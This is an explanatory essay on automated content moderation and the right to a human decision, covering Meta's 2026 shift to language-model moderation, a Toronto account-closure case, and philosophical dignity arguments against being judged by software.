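# Human dignity objections to automated decisions about speech, and the right to appeal to a human

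## How platforms decide what stays up, and where people come in

Content moderation is how a platform decides which posts to remove, hide, demote, label or leave up, and which accounts to restrict or close. The large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes most of these decisions. Many people object to software judging what they said, often because it makes mistakes. According to the dignity objection, a platform that lets a machine alone judge a person wrongs that person whatever the outcome, even if the machine is right. Lawmakers, above all in the European Union, have responded with rights to appeal and sometimes with a right to have a human reconsider the decision. How useful these rights are depends on what happens inside a platform between the upload and the final decision, and on what the human is there to do.

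### The Toronto case

On 24 September 2026 Meta closed Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook account, her Instagram account from 2011, and an Instagram account for her dog. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) gives her version of what followed. Meta's only explanation was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She asked for a review, and a chatbot told her that the review had been unsuccessful and the account was "permanently disabled". She had paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes direct help from human agents, but she still reached nobody. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that relays a CBC News interview with her, she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the button to appeal, she learned that her case was closed and that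 she could not appeal again.

Nearly all of this comes from Ault, since Meta did not answer the reporters' questions directly. She had not posted on Facebook in years. She suspects a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure, and Meta had linked her phone number to a person in India. If she is right, the dispute was about who had used the account and had little to do with anything she had said. Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University, told The Canadian Press that cases like hers are a matter of "platform accountability", not customer service, and that regulation should cover people's ability to talk to a human at the company.

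It is also unclear whether a person at Meta ever looked at Ault's case. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* attributes the closing of the case to Meta's AI, but Meta wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures. Ault would have seen the same messages whether a reviewer glanced at the file and a chatbot passed on the verdict, or nobody looked at it.

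### The path of a post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a burnt lasagne with the caption "I am going to kill my husband". Platforms differ in the details and do not publish all of them, but the post would typically go through roughly the following process.

Software first reduces the photograph to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already judged to be illegal or against the rules, such as known images of child sexual abuse. Hashes made for this purpose still match after someone resizes or recompresses the picture. If the software finds a match, it blocks the upload. Nobody reviews the new post, so the software is applying a judgment that a person made earlier about the same picture. This works well for pictures that are unacceptable in any setting, but less well for material such as a propaganda video that a journalist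 reposts to report on it.

The lasagne post matches nothing, so it goes on to the classifiers. These are programs trained on many posts that people have labelled, and each one scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Staff at the platform choose the thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they set the system to remove anything scoring above 0.95 for threats, leave up anything below 0.60 and send the rest for review. The software then decides the posts above 0.95 and below 0.60, but the thresholds staff chose determine how many innocent posts come down. If a score of 0.96 means a 96 percent chance of a violation, then one in 25 of the posts removed at that score broke no rule. A higher removal threshold would spare some of those posts but leave more real threats online.

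Our caption contains the word "kill" and a target, and it scores 0.80. Until recently, a post like this would have gone to a person, often one working for a contractor. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes how Meta used AI to detect spam and abuse at scale and paid moderators at companies like Accenture to review posts by hand. Now the post may go to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read the caption, apply the written rule and explain its answer. Older classifiers struggle with satire and with changes in how people talk. LLMs are supposed to do better, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The article also reports that Meta trains its models on human reviewers' past decisions, which means the models learn from the people they are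 replacing.

The platform may let the LLM's answer stand, or it may pass the post to a human reviewer, who decides after seeing the post, the rule and sometimes the LLM's suggestion. This work can harm reviewers, which matters when deciding how much human review to keep. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

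If the post comes down, software sends the user a notice. People wrote the template for that notice, and the amount of detail they included largely determines what the user can argue in an appeal. A user who knows which post broke which rule can reply that it was a joke about dinner, but Ault's notice did not give enough detail for a specific reply.

In an internal appeal, a user asks the platform itself to reconsider its decision. Software, an LLM or a person may decide the appeal, depending on the platform and the type of decision. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers, lost her accounts when Meta flagged them for fraud and deception, and an automated system then rejected her appeal, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Even when a person decides, the user may be unable to argue their case. One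 user complained in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that the appeal form left no way to write a proper response.

The last stage is outside review by people who do not work for the platform. Meta's users may be able to turn to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review a small selection of its decisions. Users in the European Union may be able to use an independent dispute settlement body certified under EU law, and anyone with enough money and patience can try going to court. Most users never get this far. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, wrote in a 2026 case about account bans that users are "often unable to appeal", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026). Press coverage can be an unofficial route. After The New York Times profiled several users whose accounts Meta's AI had deleted, and pointed the accounts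 out to the company, Meta restored some of them.

### Meta's move to language models in 2026

The LLM step is the newest part of this path, and Meta began to expand it quickly in 2026. In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that typically responds in under five seconds and can help users see why a post came down, what their appeal options are and what happens next. It also announced a plan to hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, deploying each system only once it had consistently outperformed current methods. Meta said technology was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals of account disablement and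 reports to law enforcement.

By June the change looked faster. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over half of all human review requests at Meta, and that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same story, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to four people familiar with the matter and dates the first part of the shift to 2026, while The Decoder dates it to 2025. The summary also says that human reviewers have usually handled users' appeals.

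The figure of one half refers only to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, which are the doubtful ones, like the lasagne post. Classifiers were already deciding the clear cases. So for a growing share of posts, an appeal is now the first point, rather than the second, at which a person might read what the user wrote.

Meta's staff and management disagree about how well this is going. Employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), others told the Guardian in November that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and that users had a harder time getting mistakes fixed. Meta rejects the criticism and points to tests in which its models made fewer errors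 than people. Both sides could be right, because Meta is reporting an average, while its employees are describing particular kinds of post, especially in languages other than English, and what happens to users after a mistake.

### Deciding, confirming and supervising

"Human involvement" covers several different arrangements. If an LLM removes the lasagne post and nobody looks at it, the decision is solely automated, meaning it was taken without meaningful human involvement. If the LLM marks the post as a threat and a moderator has to click "confirm" before it comes down, a person has formally made the decision. Whether she has also made it in substance depends on whether she had the time, information and freedom to disagree, because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions (automation bias).

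In system-level supervision, people check samples, rules and error rates instead of each contested case. Meta describes something similar, writing that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, then tracks accuracy and adjusts the model. Supervisors could discover that the model misreads jokes about murder and have it corrected by next month, but they might never see the lasagne post, which could stay down.

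In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a way to sort these cases by what the person's contribution causes. If the system cannot produce a decision without her, her role is constitutive, which is how they understand "human in the loop". If the system would produce a decision anyway and she can only prevent or change it, her role is corrective, or "on the loop". The moderator who must click "confirm" has a constitutive role, while a supervisor who can step in and someone who hears appeals against automatic removals both have corrective roles.

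That test is useful for describing how a system is set up, but it cannot show whether anyone has considered what the user said. A moderator who confirms every suggestion without reading the post counts as constitutive, even though she has judged nothing. Someone who carefully reads an appeal counts only as corrective, yet she may be the only person who ever thinks about the post. Baum and Laux separate the causal question from the legal requirements for human oversight, which they read as including a real ability to intervene effectively.

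### What the person is for

It helps to ask what a human would do in an appeal before asking whether the appeal needs one. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article about automated decisions of every kind, that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say what the human is for. They list nine reasons a lawmaker might want one. The table applies each reason to an appeal against a removed post or a closed account.

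| Role | What the person would do in an appeal |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Find and change a wrong decision, whether the cause is a plain error, a rule that misfires in this setting or a bias in the system |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails, for instance during a wave of mistaken bans |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the user can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the user whom the decision affects |
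| Accountability | Carry liability or blame for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the platform has done something, or stand in for other people and for human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that would otherwise go to a machine |
| Interface | Connect the user with the system |

One person can fill several of these roles at once. Crootof and colleagues stress that not all of the roles make a system more accurate. A lawmaker might knowingly accept worse performance for the sake of another value.

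The corrective role is the easiest to measure, and their main example of it comes from welfare. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud, charge them and begin to garnish their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap, and even with them the process was wrong nearly half the time.

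Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the hope that a person will simply supply whatever the machine lacks. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Meta's March announcement ends with much the same idea, with people doing what they do best and technology doing what it does best. But combining people and machines changes both. Someone whose job becomes watching a mostly reliable system must stay vigilant for long stretches, which people do badly.

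An appeal can serve one purpose on the list and fail another. A reviewer who restores the lasagne post without comment has corrected the error but given no reasons. If an LLM upholds the removal and explains how the rule on threats applies, the user has reasons to contest, but no person has taken responsibility for them. A friendly support agent who can't reopen the case is only an interface, and talking to him would not count as human review, which requires somebody who can change the decision. A reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes may only give the platform someone to blame.

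Ault's complaint combines several of these. She lost the accounts, she did not learn which rule she had broken, and she could not find a person to talk to. If Meta's software had restored everything within the hour, it would have corrected the error as well as any human reviewer could. People who hold the dignity objection think Meta could still have wronged her by leaving the judgment to a machine.

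## The dignity argument against being judged by a machine

Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least four reasons why it would have been wrong for Meta's software to judge Jasmine Ault, even if it had quickly restored her accounts. They are that software treats the person it judges as a thing, that nobody has heard her, that her judge could never be in her position, and that nobody is accountable for the decision. All four are often called "dignity" arguments, although they rest on different premises and call for different remedies. None depends on the decision being about speech, so all four would apply equally to a refused loan.

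### A correct removal that nobody saw

Most complaints about automated moderation, like Ault's, mix several grievances. We can identify the objections to being judged by a machine by considering a case in which the decision is correct and the platform explains it.

Suppose a man gets into a dispute about parking in a neighbourhood group and writes, under a neighbour's photo, that people from her country are vermin. The platform forbids comparing people to animals because of their nationality. A classifier scores the comment at 0.99, and two seconds later software removes it and sends the man a notice that quotes the comment and cites the rule. Nobody at the platform learns that the comment existed, though any competent reviewer would have removed it too.

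If a dignity argument still applies when the comment was harmful and the platform sent a notice, it is an objection to machine judgment itself. If it applies only when the comment was harmless or the platform sent no notice, better software or better notices would resolve it.

### Treating a person as an object

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because it means a passenger may use a bus driver to get to work, as long as she also treats him as someone with purposes of his own.

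German constitutional lawyers turned a similar idea into a legal test called the object formula, under which the state violates human dignity when it makes a person a mere object of its actions. Its best-known application concerns a law Germany passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which let the armed forces shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, held that the law was incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The court rejected the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon, saying that this view turned the victims into objects and that the state may not make people "the mere object of state actions" (translation quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2006). *On treating persons as ends*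 (Moller, 2006) connects the ruling with Kant's rule.

To get from there to software, one needs the idea that software deals only with a person's data and never with the person. Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, has collected the reasons lawmakers give for restricting automated decisions. According to Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, one of them is that such decisions replace human beings with their "data shadows". The philosopher Christine Susienka makes the complaint more personal. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, writes that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Put together, the argument is:

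1. Nobody may treat a person merely as an object.
2. If a person is judged and nobody involved regards him as a person, he is treated merely as an object.
3. Software handles data about people and cannot regard anyone as a person.
4. Therefore, whoever leaves a judgment about someone entirely to software treats him merely as an object.

The second premise looks weak. The passengers on the hijacked plane would have died to save people on the ground, though they had done nothing to cause the situation. The man in the parking dispute lost a comment because of what he chose to write, under a rule he could have followed. The German court made a similar distinction when it reasoned that a state that shoots down a plane carrying only attackers does not treat them as objects, because it holds them responsible for their own choices. In a 1970 ruling on wiretapping, it had also conceded that the law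 often treats people as objects in a loose sense, since they must obey it regardless of their interests, and that the formula can only indicate a direction. So by the court's own reasoning, removing the comment is probably not a violation, even setting aside that the formula binds the German state and the platform is a company.

The argument is stronger against decisions based on whom a person resembles. Suppose the software had closed the man's account because his login times and contacts looked like those of known fraudsters. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, notes that sorting people by their group is hard to reconcile with respecting each of them as a unique human being. That objection would hold even if the man turned out to be a fraudster. But Susienka goes too far when she adds that probability provides no information about any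 individual case. A probability is evidence about the case, sometimes good evidence, and a human moderator who recognises a scam also draws on scams she has seen before.

Human bureaucracies also treat people as files. A moderator who clears hundreds of posts in a shift is unlikely to regard each user as a unique human being. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report a related complaint from critics of the right to explanation, who think it holds algorithms to a standard that public offices and service companies have never met. One reply is that a clerk can at least consider things that aren't in the file. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out that a computer system can't consider information it isn't set up to take in. That is true of software that accepts only certain fields, but much less true of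 an LLM, which can read whatever a user types, including things that nobody planned for.

A more consistent reply would be that the clerk who never looks up also wrongs people. But the argument would then be about processing people in bulk, and a platform wouldn't solve that problem by replacing its software with hurried contractors.

Taken literally, the objectification argument implies that a human must make the first decision, because an appeal comes only after a machine has judged the user. No large platform could do this for every post. A narrower, more realistic requirement is that a person look at what the user actually did before the platform closes an account because of a statistical profile.

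### Being heard

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing, partly because he could get one afterwards. The court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected that this calculation left something out. It values a hearing only as a way to avoid mistakes, so a hearing that never changed a result would be worth nothing. Mashaw went on to develop a "dignitary" theory of due process, on which taking part in a decision about your own life matters to your self-respect whether or not you change the outcome. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued along similar lines that applying a rule to a person is unlike dealing with a dangerous animal,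 because the person has a point of view that deserves attention. Applied to machines, the argument would be:

1. Whoever passes final judgment on a person owes him a chance to give his side.
2. They owe him this even if nothing he says would change the result.
3. Only another person can hear him in the sense that matters.
4. Therefore, a final judgment by a machine alone wrongs him, even when it is correct.

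Mashaw's theory supports the first two premises. They don't rule out removing the vermin comment before hearing from the man, since an official may often act first and listen later when waiting would do harm. But the platform must give him a way to respond. Otherwise it wrongs him, even though it was right about the comment. If he can respond and chooses not to, he has had his chance. So far the objection is to denying him a response, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. An appeal form without room for a proper response, like the one a user described to the Oversight Board, is therefore inadequate no matter who reads it.

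The third premise concerns the machine. An LLM can read the man's explanation, answer it point by point and restore the comment if the explanation is good enough. If hearings are valuable because people can influence the decision and get reasons for it, an LLM can hold one.

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) gives reason to think something would still be missing. It starts from a "second-personal" account of dignity, on which, roughly, people respect each other by recognising each other's authority to make demands and expect answers. Chatbots imitate the language of this exchange but lack the moral and rational capacities behind it, so a user who treats one with respect gets none in return. The paper concludes that such interactions are incompatible with the user's dignity.

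The paper is about chatbots in general, but an appeal is a good example. Suppose the man writes that he was angry and is ashamed, and the system replies that it understands how he feels. On the second-personal view, nothing has understood him, and the warm tone encourages him to believe otherwise. This is a fair criticism of chatbots that imitate sympathy, but a weaker criticism of a plain form that says software will check the answer against the rule, because the form doesn't encourage the user to treat it as a person. Someone who thinks the man has a claim to recognition itself, as well as a claim not to be misled about it, will still want a human reader. Mashaw's theory doesn't settle whether he has that claim to recognition, because Mashaw was writing about the procedures of government offices, where a person was normally available to listen.

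Some writers want hearings on platforms for more practical reasons. Fischman-Afori (2024), in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, borrows three requirements from administrative law: understandable reasons, case-by-case review by people who can use their own discretion, and a chance for users to be heard and supply information. She expects these to protect individual rights, improve decisions, reduce the chilling effect on speech and build trust. Most of these benefits depend on how well the alternatives work, so a sufficiently accurate and trusted machine could weaken her case for human discretion in a way it could not weaken Mashaw's case for hearings.

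Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who can't tell why the system made them. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised. His argument is therefore about what people will accept, and a platform could in principle win their acceptance without giving them what it owes them. Where a platform can't explain each decision, he allows for substitutes such as published principles for the whole system, short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to get a second look. The man with the vermin comment already has a reason. Under Abiri's account, he would also get a credible second look, but it isn't obvious that a person would have to provide it.

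The user also needs grounds for objecting if a hearing is to be worth anything. Huang and Grote define contestability as having enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They examine "counterfactual" explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. The man might learn that his comment would have stayed up if it had not mentioned a nationality. Such explanations are easy to understand, but they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation, and they leave the user to spot the error. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The man could then try the comment with another nationality and see whether the system protects everyone equally, which a single reviewer might struggle to tell him.

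The remedy is a hearing, which can come after the removal. If the third premise is true, a human must hear the appeal and read what the user wrote. In either case, the argument gives no reason to have a person make the first decision.

### A judge who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, ask what the judge and the judged have in common. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could be a defendant herself one day, before a jury that might include him. They think this possibility brings a "there but for the grace of god" quality to the judgment and makes it a form of self-rule. The argument goes roughly as follows:

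1. In a democracy, the people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment and its effects.
2. A machine is not vulnerable in this way.
3. Therefore, judgment by a machine violates a democratic ideal, however accurate the machine is.

They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their reason is "deontic", meaning it does not depend on results, so it would hold even if machines did better by every practical measure.

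The philosopher John Tasioulas has a similar worry. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he asks how it would feel to live under judgments by machines that "do not have a share in human solidarity". In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he observes that people value trial by their peers even if a legal expert would make better decisions.

This argument does find a wrong in the test case. The man's comment broke the rule and he received reasons, but his judge was not vulnerable to the same treatment, and even a long and courteous appeal before an LLM would not have changed that. Of the four arguments, this one depends least on the decision being mistaken or unexplained.

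The role-reversal argument is hard to carry over from juries to platforms. A jury belongs to a system of self-government in which citizens make the laws, at least indirectly, and apply them to each other. Users don't make Meta's rules, so putting a human moderator back in charge would not give them self-rule. The moderator may well have an account and live under the same rules, which makes the roles reversible in a limited sense. But she may also work for a contractor and have to apply a detailed policy even if she disagrees with it. If role reversal is what matters, a panel of fellow users would be a better remedy than a contractor's employee.

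Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the first premise. He accepts that human judges should be vulnerable to their own kind of judgment, but thinks this serves further ends that a society with AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, vulnerability might keep judges from being harsher than they would want others to be with them. If that is its purpose, a platform could seek the same restraint by letting people who live under the rules set the penalties and test the software. Whether that is enough depends on whether role reversal matters apart from its effects.

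Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Suppose the man's brother had died the day before he posted the comment, and the comment earned him the last warning before the platform closes his account. A reviewer who has lost someone herself might cancel the warning even though he deserved it. A platform could tell an LLM to be lenient with bereaved users, but that seems more like adding an exception to a rule than like someone forgiving him. It is debatable how much this difference matters to a man who keeps his account either way.

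Mercy also makes more sense for penalties than for removals. Restoring the comment would be generous to the man but would hurt the neighbour he insulted, whereas cancelling the warning would hurt her much less. So even if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right, their argument mostly supports having a person with real permission to be lenient decide on account closures and similar penalties. Strictly, it requires that person to make the first decision. An appeal would involve a peer only for users who know they can appeal and have the energy to do so.

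### Somebody to answer for it

Many people who ask for a human want somebody they can hold responsible. The Blog of the APA argues that this need doesn't go away as systems improve, because even the most accurate system may make errors, and outputs that are technically correct may still do harm. Shany adds that it can be hard to identify the responsible human when many parties have contributed to a system that behaves unpredictably, and that this may erode people's right to an effective remedy. In premises:

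1. Whoever exercises power over a person must be able to own the decision, which includes defending it and taking the blame if it was wrong.
2. Software cannot own a decision.
3. When software alone decides, no person owns the decision either.
4. Therefore, a decision by software alone wrongs the person subject to it.

The natural objection is to the third premise. People wrote the rule against comparing nationalities to vermin, other people chose the threshold, and the company deployed the system. If the man complains, the company can say that it stands by the removal. Hash matching involves human judgment even more directly, since a person has already judged the same picture.

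The objection succeeds against this version of the argument. A platform could name an executive who answers for a class of automated removals, defends them in public and faces consequences if the system makes mistakes. She would be responsible for the removal of the vermin comment without reading it, much as a newspaper's publisher can be responsible for an article she hasn't seen. The argument rules out decisions that everyone blames on the software. Under this argument, the man in the test case was wronged only if nobody would have answered for the decision had he asked. The remedy is to name a responsible person with enough authority to put things right.

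Susienka is concerned with a "responsibility gap" that remains even when an AI's decision is correct and human experts agree with it. She thinks the usual question in writing on these gaps, whom to hold accountable after a bad outcome, misses the most important part. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which every moral agent is entitled to simply for being one. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to endorse the judgment for that particular individual, knowing what it will mean for him. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She also thinks that handing such decisions to AI degrades the people who do so, because they gradually stop using their own moral capacities.

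This lets Susienka answer the point that people wrote the rules. She agrees that human choices shape these systems throughout. A bank, for example, may tune its software to reject risky borrowers even though the software will then reject some safe ones. But the people who make such choices decide about kinds of cases. They have never heard of the man in the parking dispute, and none of them has decided that this penalty is right for him. Legislators also decide about kinds of cases when they write criminal laws, and we still want a judge to sentence the defendant.

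She also considers the objection that she has assumed, without argument, that AI systems can't be moral agents. She grants that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but thinks they lack the self-consciousness, embodied experience and shared vulnerability that recognition requires. Even if a future system were capable of recognition, she would still ask whether people should hand over a duty that arises from their relationships with one another. This means that progress in AI wouldn't by itself defeat her conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion depend on what kind of relationship the people involved have.

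This argument is hard to apply to content moderation. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions and concentrates on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. Deleting a rude comment is far from high-stakes. Closing an account that holds 20 years of someone's memories or supports a business is a better candidate, but someone would still have to show that a platform's staff owe users anything like what a doctor owes a patient. That is probably easier to show for platforms that people can't realistically avoid.

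If Susienka's argument does apply, it requires a human to make the first decision, and to do more than sign off on a system's result. She doubts that people with the power to override a system would do so often, given the pressure to go along with its results. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The named executive who satisfies the ordinary answerability argument would not satisfy Susienka's, because the executive never considered the man at all.

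### Shany's case for a human right

In his 2023 article, Shany asks whether all this could support a human right to a human decision. He writes that such a right would have to be new, because it is hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and due process. It would belong to everyone, nobody could lose it, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as officials. He thinks new human rights usually win acceptance through a mix of moral arguments, an analysis of the problem and the harm it causes, and broad political support. By this standard he finds the right to a human decision "well on its way", because laws and charters in several parts of the world already contain some version of it.

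Shany's moral case draws on several of the arguments above. The lawmakers he surveys worry about arbitrary power, missing accountability, people's inability to participate in decisions about them, discrimination, and decisions without empathy. In the 2025 paper, he separates the flaws that make automated systems poor decision-makers from what he calls their inhumanity, their inability to feel empathy or relate to people as people. Only the inhumanity would remain in the test case. He writes that the demand to avoid automated decisions "touches upon basic human dignity considerations" which could justify a new norm. This claim is cautious, and he doesn't argue at length that a correct and well-explained machine decision wrongs anyone.

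He may not need to, given his aim. In his abstract for a talk, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he says he mainly examines how people have justified the right so far and whether their reasons fit the usual pattern for human rights. He shows that many lawmakers share the worry. But a law that copies an earlier law adds little evidence that the worry is sound, and political support could grow for decades without anyone testing the philosophical premise.

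In his 2025 paper, Shany gives content moderation as an example of AI replacing people without posing a serious conceptual challenge, since both human teams and software can restrict speech. He says the difference is often one of scope, speed and scale. He also accepts that people may sometimes have good reason to insist on AI, where it does better than humans.

The remedy depends on which form the right takes. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Shany discusses similar options. The man in the parking dispute could appeal to a human if he had a right to contest, or have a human make the first decision if he had a right to opt out. An opt-out would be odd on a platform, because people who planned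 to post abuse would have an incentive to choose the slower human review. *The right to human decision* points out that people and AI increasingly decide together, so a legislature would have to say how much of a decision a person must make for it to count as human.

### Whether dignity is too vague to guide law

One objection to basing a legal right on dignity is that the word means too little, or too many things. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity was a useless concept in medical ethics because it meant no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. In a 2008 article, the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden compared how courts use the word. He found a shared core, including the idea that every human being has intrinsic worth that others should respect, but little agreement on what follows from it in practice.

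In the parking dispute, a court cannot choose between the two sides on the basis of dignity alone, because both can claim it. The man can say that a machine's judgment offends his dignity, while his neighbour can say that the comment offends hers, and that the offence grows with every hour it stays up waiting for a human reviewer.

The history of the word "dignity" adds to the confusion. Tamez and Symons (2026) explain that it once referred to things like honour and social standing, while modern debates usually connect it with each person's intrinsic value. If dignity is intrinsic value, software can't take it away, so anyone who objects has to say what the software does wrong. Susienka answers that dignity remains intact, but treatment can still be degrading when it signals a failure to take a person's dignity seriously. She prefers a broad conception of dignity at this stage of the debate.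 That may be sensible in philosophy, where a broad term can keep people from overlooking something, but a moderator or judge needs to know which treatment is degrading.

The best reply to Macklin is to follow her recommendation and drop the word "dignity". "The user can answer the charge before someone with the power to restore the post" is precise enough to put in a statute, and so is "a named officer answers for automated account closures". Both follow from arguments people make in the name of dignity, and neither requires a court to define it. The role-reversal argument also works without the word, though a legislature would have to decide who counts as a user's peer. Dropping the word weakens the objectification argument most. Without a further account of what it means to treat someone as an object, a legislature could not use that argument to distinguish removing the vermin comment from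 closing an account because of a statistical profile.

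## Why speech is thought to need a human judge

Few people mind when software filters their spam, and many accept software that scores their loan applications. Some of the same people object strongly when software removes something they wrote. The general dignity arguments don't explain this difference, since they apply to a refused loan as much as to a removed post.

People who think speech is special usually rely on one or more of three claims. One is that a post's meaning depends on context, which software can't understand. Another is that speaking is how people take part in a community, so silencing someone affects their standing in it as well as their interests. The last is that filtering posts before anyone sees them resembles prior restraint, censorship that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Better software could make the claim about context false.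 The claims about standing and prior restraint would still hold if the software were perfectly accurate, but it is less clear that they require a human judge.

### The same words in different settings

The comment in the parking dispute said that people from the neighbour's country are vermin. The neighbour might repost it and add "this is what he called us". A satirist might give the line to a pompous politician, and a historian might quote it from a 1930s newspaper. A sensible rule forbids only the original comment, even though the offending words are the same in each case.

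Slurs are harder still, because members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with affection or pride. Dietrich, a philosopher, adds in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks* (2024) that people who spread hate invent codes and new labels to avoid removal. A filter that looks for bad words will therefore remove some harmless speech and miss some hate speech.

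Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found that AutoMod, the tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch, both missed hateful messages and blocked harmless ones. They sent more than 107,000 comments through it in private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22 percent of the hateful comments. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod caught all of them. It also blocked 89.5 percent of a set of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. Language models prompted with Twitch's guidelines were better than AutoMod at recognising hate.

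David Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on free expression, argued influentially in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* that algorithms, unlike humans, were "today not capable of evaluating cultural context, detecting irony" or doing the analysis needed to identify hate speech. He gave the example of an Instagram tool that treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data often linked the word with "illegal". Since platforms lose little by removing too much, he expected software to remove harmless posts by default.

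Kaye asked companies to have people review users' complaints. He also doubted that an automated complaints system could provide an effective remedy, because it would lack discretion, analysis of context and independent judgment. Better models can improve the analysis of context, but a review isn't independent if the same model made the original decision.

### The breast cancer post

In a well-known case that the Oversight Board decided on 28 January 2021, software missed the context of an Instagram post. A user in Brazil had posted a pink image in October 2020 for Pink October, a campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples.

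A classifier trained to find nudity detected the image in a breast cancer awareness post, and Facebook (now Meta) removed the post automatically. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company's systems failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the image. Facebook's rules banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for breast cancer awareness. The software identified the nudity correctly but removed a post that the rules allowed. When software does all the removing, an exception it can't detect doesn't protect the user. The Board observed that the policies are then essentially embedded in the code.

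The user appealed to Facebook, but it is unclear whether a person read the appeal. Facebook had said publicly that people would not review every appeal, and that the pandemic had reduced its capacity to review them. It noticed the mistake only after the Board selected the case on 1 December. It restored the post early that month, well after Pink October had ended.

Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case, since everyone now agreed that the post should stay up. It also argued that the outcome mattered, not whether software or a person had removed the post. The Board rejected the request and examined how the post had been removed. It held that the user still had a right to be heard and to receive a full explanation.

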